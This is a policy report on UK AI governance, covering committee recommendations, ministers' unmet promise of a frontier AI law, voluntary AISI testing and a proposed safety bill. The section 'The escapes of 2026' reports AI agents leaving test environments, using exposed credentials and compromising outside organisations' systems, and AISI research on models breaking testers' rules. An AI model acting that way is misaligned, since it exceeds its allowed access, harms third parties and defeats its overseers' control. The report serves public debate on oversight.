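The lawyer Tom Whittaker's *Governance of AI* goes through the government's reply to the report's 62 recommendations. The committee had asked ministers to be ready to legislate, and they said they intended to, with requirements for companies developing the most powerful models. The law firm Wiggin's *Governance of AI* quotes them as planning "highly targeted" legislation for "the handful of companies" at the frontier. They would consult shortly, and according to A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the consultation would cover how the law would identify the models it applied to. A separate government document published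 three days later put the consultation in spring 2025.

Ministers also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, which means that an Act of Parliament would establish the institute and define its functions. At present ministers can rename it, move it to another department or abolish it without asking Parliament, and they have since renamed and moved it.

Spring 2025 passed without a consultation. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* records that in July the government told the Lords that one "will be launched", and that it would be "very wrong to try to rush this". By then the minister was talking about a "more widespread AI Bill", although the bill promised in January was a narrow one. A wider bill takes longer to prepare, which may explain some of the delay, but not why ministers could not consult on the narrow one. Hansard records that in November 2025 a peer asked whether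 the consultation would cover digital identity. The minister spoke mostly about a different consultation, on digital identity cards, and offered to take the question back.

Ministers then said less about the subject. When peers asked about AI legislation in the Lords on 16 July 2026, the minister's opening reply included praise for AISI and mention of a bill to make regulation more favourable to growth, but no mention of a consultation. By early December 2026, almost two years after the promise, the government had not published any proposals for a frontier AI law.

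The promise to put the AI Security Institute (AISI) on a statutory footing disappeared more quickly. In February 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, explained the institute's new name by emphasising national security and crime. In July an MP asked whether he planned to give it statutory powers. A junior minister, Feryal Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied without mentioning the institute. She said that AI was "the defining opportunity of our generation" and that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems. In April 2026 Narayan described the institute's job as building an evidence base for government. In September, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the JCHR pointed out that AISI still had no statutory power. It still had none when the BIST Committee reported two months later.

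The promise was also more modest than it sounded, because a statutory footing would not have given AISI any power over developers. In their reply, ministers said it would strengthen the institute's role in "leading voluntary collaboration with AI developers". It would have made AISI more permanent and perhaps more independent of ministers.

In January 2018 the government said it intended to put the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation on a statutory footing "in due course". The Lords AI committee thought this would make the centre quite like a regulator, and warned ministers not to create one by accident. The government never legislated, and the centre ended up as a unit of the science department, under another name.

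### Do committees change policy?

One broken promise is poor evidence about committees in general. The best-known attempt to measure their influence is a 2013 journal article on Commons select committees by Meghan Benton and Meg Russell. They examined the work of seven committees between 1997 and 2010 and interviewed more than 50 people in Parliament and government.

Benton and Russell split the committees' reports into individual recommendations and coded each one by the kind of action it called for and how large a change it would require. They read the government's written response to judge whether ministers had accepted each recommendation, then looked for evidence of whether it had been carried out. They therefore measured acceptance and implementation separately, which matters a great deal for AI.

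The Nuffield Foundation's *The impact of house of commons select committees* estimates that select committees probably produced almost 1,500 reports in the years it covers, with about 19,000 recommendations aimed at central government. Governments responded favourably to around 40% of the recommendations in the study, and a similar share were implemented. Only about 20% of the recommendations concerned a government's flagship policies, and around 40% asked for a small change or for ministers to carry on as they were. Larger requests succeeded less often, but about a third still did.

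That is better than cynics would expect, but it is limited evidence of committees' influence. Ministers may already have been planning what a committee recommended. A count gives the same weight to a request for better guidance as to a request for a new regulator. The two 40% figures may not cover the same recommendations, since governments drop some they have accepted and sometimes carry out ones they first refused. The data also end in 2010, just as MPs began electing committee chairs and members, which may have changed how committees behave.

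Creating a new law and regulator would be a much bigger change than most of the study's "larger" recommendations called for, so one in three is probably too high a starting estimate of an AI bill's chances.

Counting recommendations also misses some of committees' influence. The Nuffield Foundation describes a deterrent effect, in which ministers and officials take more care over a decision if they expect to defend it before a committee. Benton and Russell called this "generating fear". They also found that a committee can tip a close debate, as the Health Committee did over smoking in 2005.

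The government wanted to ban smoking in most enclosed public places but exempt some pubs and private clubs, while the Health Committee argued for a complete ban. In February 2006 ministers gave their MPs a free vote, and the Commons chose the complete ban. The committee had a strong argument and good timing, but it also had a government bill before Parliament that MPs could amend, which the committees calling for an AI law have not had.

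Later research has mostly complicated the picture. The Institute for Government's *Select committees under scrutiny* looked at the 2010 to 2015 parliament, by which time several committees had clearly become more prominent but had less clearly gained influence over government. Publicity is easy to observe, but it does not by itself show results. The same caution applies to the hearing of 13 October 2026, which newspapers in several countries reported.

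The political scientist Caygill extended Benton and Russell's approach to post-legislative scrutiny, in which committees check how existing Acts are working, and covered the Lords as well as the Commons. He found that governments were much more willing to accept weak recommendations than strong ones, and argued that committees respond by asking for less so that more is accepted. If so, a high acceptance rate might partly reflect a committee's caution.

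SITC demanded a bill in 2023 but asked ministers only to "stand ready" in 2024. The change fits this pattern, although the election could also explain it. Ministers accepted the weaker request and then failed to act on it.

### The same test applied to AI

The table applies Benton and Russell's two questions to eight AI recommendations from 2018 to 2024. It gives the government's answer at the time and what had happened by early December 2026.

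| Recommendation | Government's reply | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blanket AI law; rely on existing regulators (2018) | Agreed | Still the general approach in 2026 | Accepted and implemented |
| Change the definition of autonomous weapons (2018) | No plans to do so | No expert panel within the eight months | Rejected |
| Hold a global AI summit in London by the end of 2019 (2018) | No direct answer | Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 | Partly done, four years late |
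| Adopt a five-year AI strategy (2020) | Under consideration | Ten-year strategy published in September 2021 | Implemented |
| Create a Cabinet committee for AI policy (2020) | No commitment | Prime minister announced one in November 2026 | Announced, six years late |
| Put an AI bill in the next King's Speech (2023) | No bill planned | No bill | Rejected |
| Stand ready to pass an AI-specific law (2024) | Agreed, and promised to consult | No consultation or bill | Accepted, not implemented |
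| Require all public bodies to publish records of their algorithms (2024) | Mandatory for some bodies only | Slow publication | Partly done |

These eight recommendations are far too few to compare with the 40% in the study. They are also not a fair sample of the hundreds that committees have made, because they are some of the more important or easily checked ones. A stricter judge might mark some rows differently. For instance, the peers had wanted a common framework for ethical AI, but the Bletchley summit concentrated on the safety of frontier models.

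Even so, ministers' replies were a poor guide to what happened. They gave no clear answer on the summit, the strategy or the Cabinet committee, but all three eventually came about in some form. They agreed most warmly that a frontier AI law was needed, but have not introduced one. The other recommendation they clearly accepted, in 2018, was to continue without a blanket law, which required no action.

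Ministers' reply on algorithm records made progress sound greater than it was. SITC wanted every public body to complete the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form for disclosing how they use algorithms. In January 2025 ministers said the mandatory rollout was "well underway" in central departments and a priority group of around 85 other bodies. Two months later the Public Accounts Committee pointed out that only 33 records had been online in January.

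SITC also asked ministers to say which AI models AISI had been unable to access, and why. The government replied that many details of its work with developers were commercially sensitive. This small request needed no legislation, and the information would have helped Parliament judge whether voluntary testing was working.

It is much harder to say whether committees caused the steps that were taken. According to 10 Downing Street, Burnham announced the AI Cabinet committee, which he will chair, at his Liaison Committee hearing on 30 November 2026. By then he had received AISI's warning letter and had spoken to the heads of two AI companies over the weekend, so a six-year-old Lords report seems unlikely to have been the deciding factor. The hearing may have influenced the timing, since it gave him a good reason to have something to announce.

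Nobody in government has to keep a public record of what committees recommended and how much of it was done. In 2018 the Lords AI committee asked for an annual report to Parliament on progress against its recommendations. Ministers replied that they would use the standard reporting arrangements for their Industrial Strategy, which the government ended in 2021.

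## Does the UK need a new AI law, or are existing rules and voluntary testing enough?

Ministers and the committees that want a law agree that independent experts should test frontier models before release, and that AISI is good at it. They disagree about whether a legal duty would strengthen that testing or spoil an arrangement that already works. An older dispute is about whether existing regulators can cope with ordinary uses of AI in areas such as hiring, policing or benefits. The two disputes are fairly independent, since a person could think that employers need no new AI rules and still want a legal right to inspect the most powerful models.

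### The case for a statute

Advocates of a law usually begin by pointing out that AISI lacks power over developers, who still judge the safety of their own models. Narayan, the AI minister, conceded this at the Business and Trade Committee in July 2026, when he told the Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard, "We cannot stop those models." AISI's director made the same concession three months later.

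Advocates also say the law puts responsibility on the wrong people. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, existing UK laws leave responsibility for AI mainly with its users rather than its designers. For example, if an employer's recruitment software discriminates, a rejected applicant can bring a claim against the employer. But the employer may have bought the software from a company that built it on someone else's model, and may have no way to find out what went wrong.

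Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025 that the UK regulates AI "only incidentally and not well". He said very few rules cover the development, hosting, sale or purchase of AI outside safety fields such as medicine. Baroness Kennedy, a Labour peer on the committee, had heard experts claim that nobody could assign responsibility when so many companies contribute to one product. She compared AI with a Ford car, saying that the company's owners may know nothing about engines but they profit from the car, so people should look to them for responsibility.

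There is at least one exception. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that model developers would face a distinct criminal liability over the ability to create child sexual abuse material. So Parliament can make developers directly liable. Advocates of an AI bill can cite this as a precedent, but ministers can equally cite it as a way to deal with a specific harm without a general AI Act.

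Another concern is that companies can withdraw voluntary commitments. Narayan himself called Britain's ability to examine models "very tenuous" at the July hearing. Access can also depend on foreign governments. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, said that the United States had delayed Britain's access to particular advanced models in recent weeks. A British statute probably could not have prevented that delay, because it would bind companies but not the US government.

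Some advocates are much more concerned with the British state's use of AI than with frontier models. In its *Response to the inquiry of the UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2025), Privacy International complains that for nearly a decade governments missed opportunities to create a legal basis for using AI tools, while continuing to push them. It wrote that in more than 30 years it had "never seen a technology deployed in the UK with this level of abandon".

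### Ministers' case for waiting

In February 2026 Narayan explained the government's reasoning to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. He said existing duties apply whether an organisation uses AI or a much simpler statistical method, and ministers would look for specific harms that the law missed and close those gaps. He thought AI was more like the internet than like medicine, so he was content for most regulators to check compliance after release. AISI would examine the largest models before release, by agreement. He had seen no reason to reform the institute's design, though he would keep it under review.

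His answer to the Business and Trade Committee in July focused on how to get safety testing rather than on avoiding regulation. He said that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had used a statute to obtain access to models before deployment. He also said Britain was the only country outside the United States that could examine the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI at that stage, and that it had gained this access through "capability, not statute". He did not rule out a statutory footing, but said anyone proposing a change would have to show that it would not put the access at risk.

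Maynard read to Narayan from *AI Scenarios 2030*, a government report which warned that AI could cause "potentially even existential harms" if governments did not intervene. Narayan called that a "pretty low-probability scenario" but took it seriously because the impact would be so high. He doubted that Britain could contain the risk, partly because Parliament has no authority over the increasingly capable Chinese models that anyone can download. He wanted the country to understand the models and prepare its infrastructure for attacks.

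His argument is reasonable, but his two facts show only that the voluntary approach came first. If no other country had tried a statute, then none had lost access because of one. The Chinese models are a good reason to doubt that Britain could keep dangerous AI out by blocking releases, but a much weaker reason to let an American company with a London office keep quiet about a serious incident.

Some people outside government also fear rushing into bad law. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former prime minister, published a report on the AI bill then expected. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII* explains that the report favoured keeping the sectoral approach and warned that a new cross-cutting regulator would mean inflexible rules that came "too much, too soon". It also said AISI should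 do science and not become a regulator. Staff from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed, including Owen Larter, who represented Google DeepMind before MPs two years later. But the report also said that existing regulators frequently lacked the money, expertise and powers to deal with AI, and it asked for funding in the next Budget.

Data protection law offers some evidence that an AI law built on broad duties could last, provided somebody has the job of interpreting them. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February that data protection principles had "stood the test of time" because they do not depend on a particular technology. He admitted that they were sometimes hard to apply to AI. For instance, people can have a right to have their data deleted, but a developer cannot simply delete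 it from a trained model, so regulators have to decide what kind of filter or block would do instead.

Delay also has drawbacks. Mary-Ann Stephenson of the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) pointed out at the same hearing that live facial recognition was first used in 2016, and that the government was only now looking into regulating it. That left ten years without any rules. But Sarah Kiden, a researcher at the University of Southampton, told the committee in October 2025 that it can be good to be second, since a country that waits can learn from others' mistakes.

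During a Lords debate in June 2026, a peer suggested that a cross-party committee of both Houses first examine the proposals for an AI bill, to reduce the risk of bad drafting (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He had sat on a similar committee that examined the Communications Act 2003. Such scrutiny would answer the complaint about haste without giving up on a law.

### Has voluntary testing worked?

Voluntary testing has given Britain more than sceptics might have expected. AISI's budget is roughly eight times that of its American equivalent, which is allocated about $10 million a year, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That fits Narayan's claim that companies cooperate because AISI has something to offer them.

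AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, based on two years of tests. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises the results. The time AISI's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Companies worked with AISI to find and fix weaknesses, so the tests probably made some products safer.

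But every system that AISI tested could still be bypassed in some way, and protection varied between companies. The 40-fold figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because it measures the effort of a team of specialists, and several hours is not long for a criminal group or a hostile state. No one can tell how much of the improvement was due to AISI, because the companies had their own reasons to strengthen their safeguards.

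Dangerous capabilities were growing at the same time. AI models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, and that year a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. By 30 November 2026 AISI was considerably more worried. In the letter that Burnham read to MPs, it said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Legal access would at least help the government find out when current techniques had failed, though it would not by itself produce better ones.

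MPs and the minister have disagreed about how good AISI's access to models is. At the July hearing of the Business and Trade Committee, Maynard said AISI had been unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model. He also said a compressed testing window had produced only interim results for two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Narayan disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models. He said the evaluations appeared in the safety documents that companies publish about their models, and offered to send the committee more detail.

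Both could be right. AISI can evaluate a model and still run out of time, or examine a version that differs from the one customers receive. If Maynard's account is accurate, the weakness is in the terms of access. That weakness seems a better argument for legislation than the claim that AISI sees nothing, because a statute could guarantee a minimum testing period and access to the final version.

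Narayan also listed only three cooperating developers, saying AISI had evaluated all their core recent models. The list leaves out Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and every Chinese company. AISI may have examined some of these other companies' models too, but he did not say so. The voluntary system depends most on the companies keenest to take part, which may not be the ones that most need checking.

Companies sometimes hold back without a legal order. On the day of Burnham's hearing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage in developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, WSOC-TV reported. The delay is a real disadvantage for a company racing its competitors, but Anthropic alone decided that six weeks was enough.

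### Would compulsion damage cooperation?

The government's case depends heavily on the idea that forcing companies to cooperate might make them less helpful. This is plausible. If a bad result could lead to a penalty, a company that now lets AISI's scientists talk to its engineers might send everything through its lawyers and hand over only what the law required.

Experience with existing British regulators is somewhat reassuring. The ICO can punish companies, but Malcolm told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that working with developers at the start of a project was among the most effective things the regulator did. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom described a similar mixture of supervision and enforcement, and said industry's response to online safety regulation had been encouraging. The comparison is imperfect because neither regulator needs the sort of access to unreleased models that AISI has,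 but both use legal powers and informal cooperation with some of the same companies.

Supporters of a law have also tried to deal with the problem. The BIST Committee wants a regulator separate from AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law. AISI would then provide the science, and the regulator would issue orders. The Tony Blair Institute report takes a similar view of this separation, although the two disagree about whether to create a new regulator. The separation would only partly help, because companies would know that AISI's findings could reach the regulator.

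The companies' positions make a general walkout look unlikely. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reports that OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety requirements, including independent assessments and rules for when AI development should slow or stop. Amodei went further in an essay in November 2026. His principles for legislation include risk assessments, auditing, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of frontier development, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026).

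These statements don't commit the companies to accepting whatever Parliament passes. Google DeepMind and Meta were less keen on a general legal framework when MPs questioned them in October. In City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, accused AI companies of lobbying governments to stall regulation. A company can support regulation in general and fight the clauses that would affect it, so its response to a draft bill would be much better evidence of its position than an essay. Still, ministers can no longer assume that the whole industry would oppose an AI law.

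### The escapes of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents reached systems outside their test environments, and advocates began to cite this as evidence that voluntary safeguards were not enough. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that its models had also used exposed credentials on other services, as Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had compromised the systems of three organisations. It said the models had internet access because of a misunderstanding with the firm that helped run the tests. Meta reported similar incidents, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

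In its September report, the JCHR cited the OpenAI incident as evidence that AI systems can ignore or override instructions, as Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* notes. AISI's research on what it calls cheating, where an AI model acts outside its task or breaks the testers' rules, also supports this. AISI suggested that more capable models might cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more damaging.

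A legal power to block the public release of a model would have come too late, because the agents escaped during testing. Legal rules about how companies contain their tests might have helped.

The arguments for and against compulsory incident reporting are more evenly balanced. OpenAI disclosed what had happened even though no British law required it to. But Anthropic found its own incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. A company can't report what it hasn't noticed, so a reporting duty would need a duty to monitor as well. The case for the law is that everyone currently relies on companies to notice incidents, disclose them voluntarily, and check for their own when a competitor reports one.

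### Do existing regulators have the money and powers?

The three regulators who appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 gave different accounts of their powers and resources. Breeze said that Ofcom had the resources to keep up, though the speed of change was difficult. Malcolm said that the ICO had sufficient powers and would soon have more, including powers to compel witnesses and to require technical reports at the provider's expense. Stephenson said that the EHRC's main problem was money. The government had said, in its response to its own AI action plan, that it would discuss regulators' future needs with them before the spending review, but Stephenson told the committee that this had not happened for the EHRC.

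None of the regulators said that a general AI law was the first thing they needed. Stephenson wanted ministers to start by funding existing regulators properly, and Computer Weekly reported a warning from the session that statutory powers alone could not deal with AI's ethical harms. This is decent support for the sectoral approach, as long as ministers fund it. But regulators rarely ask Parliament to create a rival, and each was talking about its own field.

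The gaps between fields are harder to dismiss. Birtwistle told the committee in October 2025 that no regulator covered AI in employment, recruitment, or large parts of the public sector such as benefits and tax administration. Stephenson gave the example of HM Revenue and Customs, which had used AI to look for people claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of those cases, she said, the person had not permanently left. Some had come home across the Irish land border, and others had never taken their flight.

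This was a failure of data and checking, and a department could make the same mistake with a spreadsheet. A law against harmful AI might therefore not address the problem, but a duty to test a system on real cases before using it to stop people's benefits would, whether or not it was called an AI law.

Stephenson also described an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software, which was worse at recognising black faces, failed to recognise him. The EHRC supported his case under existing law, but he could not have afforded to bring it alone. New rights would have done little for him without a cheaper way to enforce them.

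Narayan's position requires ministers to find the gaps and fill them. They have done so at least once, when the government sought powers in the Crime and Policing Bill to extend the Online Safety Act to AI chatbots it did not cover. But when Dame Chi Onwurah asked Narayan at the Joint Committee on Human Rights whether the government had finished the wider gap analysis that MPs first requested in 2023, he said he had "not seen a single look" at where the gaps on AI were. He also could not say whether regulators outside his department had done their own reviews. This was probably his most damaging answer of the year, because although existing law may well be adequate in most fields, the minister responsible for AI had no document showing that it was.

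### Would a law cost investment or help it?

Business costs come up in almost every debate about an AI law. The argument against one is that if every company that builds or uses AI has to fill in assessments and pay for audits, some will invest elsewhere or do without AI. Large companies can spread those costs over far more sales. TechRadar notes that OpenAI, which has billions of dollars, can absorb expensive independent testing much more easily than its smaller competitors can.

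OpenAI proposes applying the rules to the biggest AI companies and exempting small firms that experiment with language models. That would protect most start-ups from direct costs, but it would also let OpenAI help design the rules for its own market. Concern about small firms is a much stronger objection to a law covering every use of AI than to one covering a handful of frontier developers.

Advocates reply that uncertainty also has an economic cost. The BIST Committee argues that effective safeguards would give more businesses, especially small ones, the confidence to adopt AI. Using OECD productivity estimates, it calculates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but this figure does not show how much of that gain depends on a safety law.

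Evidence from ministers gives the confidence argument some support. Blair McDougall, then a business minister, told the Business and Trade Committee in July that businesses' use of AI was often "quite widespread but quite shallow", and that trust was part of the reason. He also pointed to autonomous ships, for which Britain had no regulatory framework. He expected that letting companies test them under a regulator's supervision would provide certainty and so attract investment. Although his government was committed to cutting regulation, he was describing at least one industry in which investors were waiting for rules.

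The lack of an AI Act has nonetheless not deterred investors in general. Narayan told the same committee that the AI growth zones, areas where the government speeds up planning for data centres, had attracted more than £28 billion of private investment. City AM cited research by the consultancy Elixir which found that nearly half of UK firms were investing heavily in AI. These figures cannot show what effect a law would have had, because planning permission, electricity and demand for computing also affect where companies build data centres. A narrow safety law for frontier developers would not change any of those factors.

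A new law might reduce the burden that existing regulation places on companies. Malcolm told the JCHR that companies sometimes complain about having to get answers from different parts of the regulatory system, which is why regulators have been looking at joint testing schemes. A single AI regulator might make this simpler, but adding one to the existing 13 regulators without settling who does what would make the problem worse.

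### How far can British law reach?

Most of the leading developers are American, and Britain has limited influence over them. Narayan told MPs that none of the three cooperating companies was in Britain "from an incorporation or training point of view", which reduced the government's options. He had been slightly more optimistic in February, when he told the JCHR that many of the people who work on Google's Gemini models were in King's Cross, London. A British law could apply to work done there, but it would have much less power over a model trained in the United States.

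Parliament can also set conditions for selling a product in Britain, wherever the seller is based. Ofcom already applies such conditions under the Online Safety Act, which covers an estimated 150,000 services. Breeze told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the threat of fines works on big technology companies because they usually have staff and investments in Britain and want to keep access to its market. For smaller, riskier services, which have less to lose, Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to restrict access, but as of February it had not tested that power.

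AI developers would probably respond similarly. OpenAI or Anthropic would have strong commercial reasons to comply with a reasonable testing requirement, particularly if other countries asked for something similar. Birtwistle noted that almost all the major AI companies had signed up to the EU's special rules for the most powerful models, although the EU is a much bigger market. A court order to internet providers would do little to stop people using a model they had already downloaded.

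A threat to keep a model out of Britain would also be awkward to carry out, because British businesses, hospitals and the people defending British computer networks would lose the use of it, while attackers abroad could go on using it. The government rejected proposals for a "kill switch", a power to shut down an AI model in an emergency, and Mondaq argues that such a power could work only with international agreement. That is largely true for a model running on servers in several countries, but a duty to let inspectors in depends less on international agreement, since Britain could make it a condition of doing business in the country.

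Burnham has put most of his effort into an international agreement, which he wants the G20 to reach in Manchester in November 2027. That would solve the problem of reach if the United States took part, but President Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The BIST Committee also supports international talks but insists that they must not delay safeguards in the UK.

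Others think Britain needs more to bargain with. Tom Ough, whose UnHerd article appears in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026), suggests building on models that anyone can download and greatly expanding Britain's data centres. Narayan's similar strategy is to secure chips, buy them from more suppliers and eventually design more of them in Britain. He told the Business and Trade Committee that success would give the country much more leverage over the next five years. Five months later, AISI told the prime minister that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months".

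## What would a safety law for the most powerful AI models contain?

*Guardrails for growth*, the November 2026 report from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, is probably the most detailed British proposal. The MPs want an AI Safety and Security Bill and a new regulator that could stop a developer from training or releasing a dangerous model. They did not draft a bill, so ministers would have to make most of the difficult choices about wording.

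The MPs also doubt that one kind of law would be enough. They suggest combining targeted rules for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal offences for people who misuse models, and an international convention. The general duty might work like the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which makes employers protect their staff as far as is reasonably practicable but doesn't list every hazard. Such a duty covers dangers nobody foresaw, but a developer may not learn what it required until a court decides, after something has gone wrong. Specific rules are clearer but go out of date faster, so it makes sense to have both.

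### The ten gaps

Britain has no legal definition of the harms an AI model must not cause, or of the level of risk at which a developer must stop. The committee wants the government to set these limits and to create a legal right of access to models so that they can be checked. According to the Society for Computers & Law (SCL), developers would have to give independent evaluators "meaningful access". A bill would need to specify which version of the model evaluators can test, for how many weeks, whether the safety filters are on or off, and whether evaluators can see records of earlier tests. Otherwise, a company could comply by handing over a finished product two days before launch.

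Three more gaps concern what happens before release. Developers don't need independent verification of their safety claims or a safety assessment before launch, and no specific rules govern how they train, contain and use models internally. Under the proposal, developers of high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence that outsiders would scrutinise, both during development and after release. When an MP asked in April 2026 about requiring independent assessments before anyone builds AI with dangerous offensive capabilities, Narayan repeated his preference for regulation at the point of use, which does little about a model that escapes during testing.

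AISI told the prime minister in November that nobody knows how to prove that a very capable model is safe. A law that demanded proof could therefore amount to a ban, and one that accepted any plausible document would only produce paperwork. A more workable rule would require the developer to address particular dangers. For example, the developer could show that its model cannot do much to help with a biological weapon, or that people outside the company cannot get at that ability. This rule would miss dangers that nobody thought to test for, which is one reason to have the general duty as well.

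The committee also wants its proposed regulator to be able to pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks the developer cannot control. California is considering similar powers. On the day the British MPs published their report, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). California could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. To do the same, the British regulator would presumably have to use its general power to pause training.

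A mistaken pause could cost a developer a lot of money and let its competitors get ahead. Time limits and a quick appeal to a tribunal would reduce that danger. A regulator also needs partial measures, such as cutting off a model's internet access, because hospitals and businesses may depend on the service. The public seems to favour strong powers. In a YouGov poll reported in City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*, 95% of people wanted a power to shut down unsafe AI, and 90% wanted developers to get approval before training a frontier model. Figures that high probably mean the questions were easy to agree with, and they don't show what people would give up in return. Pre-approval is stricter than the committee's power to pause, under which a developer could start training unless the regulator intervened.

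The committee wants compulsory reporting of both incidents and near misses, because a regulator cannot intervene in something it hasn't heard about. A near miss could be an agent trying to leave its test environment before a firewall stops it. Companies may worry that reports would reveal weaknesses to attackers or help people sue them. The bill could address much of this concern by keeping early reports confidential and having the regulator publish the lessons later. It would also need to separate serious events from trivial ones, such as a chatbot giving the wrong train times, so that the regulator doesn't spend its time on minor errors.

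The remaining gaps concern models that cannot be withdrawn once released, compensation for victims, and protection for whistleblowers. The committee wants the law to clarify who is responsible when several companies contribute to one product. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective goods, but it is unclear whether it covers software supplied without a physical product. A victim may therefore have to prove that a developer was negligent without having seen its internal records.

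British law already protects workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, including a danger to someone's health or safety and a breach of a legal obligation. But a company that breaks its own safety policy may not be breaching a legal obligation, so an employee who reports it can't be sure of protection. A bill that made some of those policies legal duties would also extend whistleblower protection. The committee also wants protected channels for reporting concerns. A channel to the regulator would help an engineer who wants to stop a release without going to a newspaper, but it would be less useful to someone who could lose shares under an American contract.

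### Who would decide what

Under the committee's proposal, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. AISI would give them the technical evidence, and the new regulator would enforce the resulting rules. SCL's summary adds that companies, the public and Parliament should know who set a limit and on what evidence, how to challenge it, and who acts when a company crosses it.

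There is a good argument for letting politicians decide how much risk is acceptable. A scientist can estimate how much a model would help a criminal group attack a bank, but has no special authority to decide whether the model's benefits justify that risk. However, a government that wants investment from an AI company might set a generous limit, or leave it vague. If ministers had to publish the limit alongside AISI's advice, MPs could at least see when ministers had ignored that advice.

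The limit would be difficult to set as a number. The Health and Safety Executive has long treated a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death as the most that an industrial site should impose on a member of the public. It can do this because engineers have decades of records of how pipes and valves fail. Nobody has comparable records for frontier AI, so the limit would probably have to describe capabilities and safeguards instead.

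### One model, from training to a serious incident

Suppose an invented company, Fernhill AI, has its staff and computers in Britain. Halfway through training a new model, Fernhill tests it and finds that it is unexpectedly good at breaking into computer systems. Fernhill carries on, gives the model to 300 of its engineers, and then sells it to the public. A month later, an agent running on the model breaks into a hospital supplier's network and copies patient records.

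| Stage | What UK authorities could do in December 2026 | What they could do under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Training | AISI can ask to test the model, and Fernhill can refuse | The regulator can require access and an independent check, and pause the training |
| Internal use | AISI can offer advice on containment | The regulator can enforce containment rules and stop the testing. Fernhill must report near misses |
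| Release | AISI can test the model by agreement but cannot block it | Fernhill must submit a safety assessment for independent scrutiny. The regulator can delay or prohibit the release |
| Serious incident | The data protection regulator can investigate the stolen records, and the police can investigate the break-in | Fernhill must report the incident. The regulator can suspend the service, and patients have a clearer route to compensation |

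The regulator could use its powers during training only if it knew the test results. The bill would therefore need to require Fernhill to report when it starts a very large training run or when a test crosses one of the limits. Otherwise, the regulator might have to rely on a worried employee to come forward.

Outsiders see least of a model during internal use. Fernhill has no customers for the model yet, so nobody outside the company would notice if it started behaving strangely. But the model can already read the company's code and use its computers, and it may be able to reach the internet. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover part of this. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told MPs that the bill brings data centres into scope because of the cyber risks they face. But rules for protecting data centres from attack would do little about an attack that starts inside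 one.

Suppose that, at release, Fernhill says its safeguards block requests for help with hacking, and AISI's testers get round them in six hours. Both findings can be correct. Fernhill might pass if ministers have said that a model must not help an ordinary user break into a computer, but it would fail if they have said it must not help an organised criminal group. The regulator could not settle this by running more tests, which is why the committee lists the missing definitions first.

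Existing law can do more after the break-in than campaigners sometimes suggest. The hospital supplier would normally have to tell the data protection regulator within 72 hours, and the regulator could order Fernhill to stop using personal data unlawfully, which might force it to suspend the service. The police could have more trouble, because the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime for a person to gain access to a computer intentionally and without permission, and perhaps nobody at Fernhill or its customer intended to do that. The committee's request for suitable criminal offences might matter here.

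*AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), reports that ministers have also recently announced a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used this power by mid-October. Such regulations could perhaps make a chatbot company remove illegal images, but they probably could not pause Fernhill's training run.

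The example favours the committee's case because Fernhill is in Britain, and a British regulator would have had little chance of stopping a training run in Virginia.

### Which models should count as high-risk?

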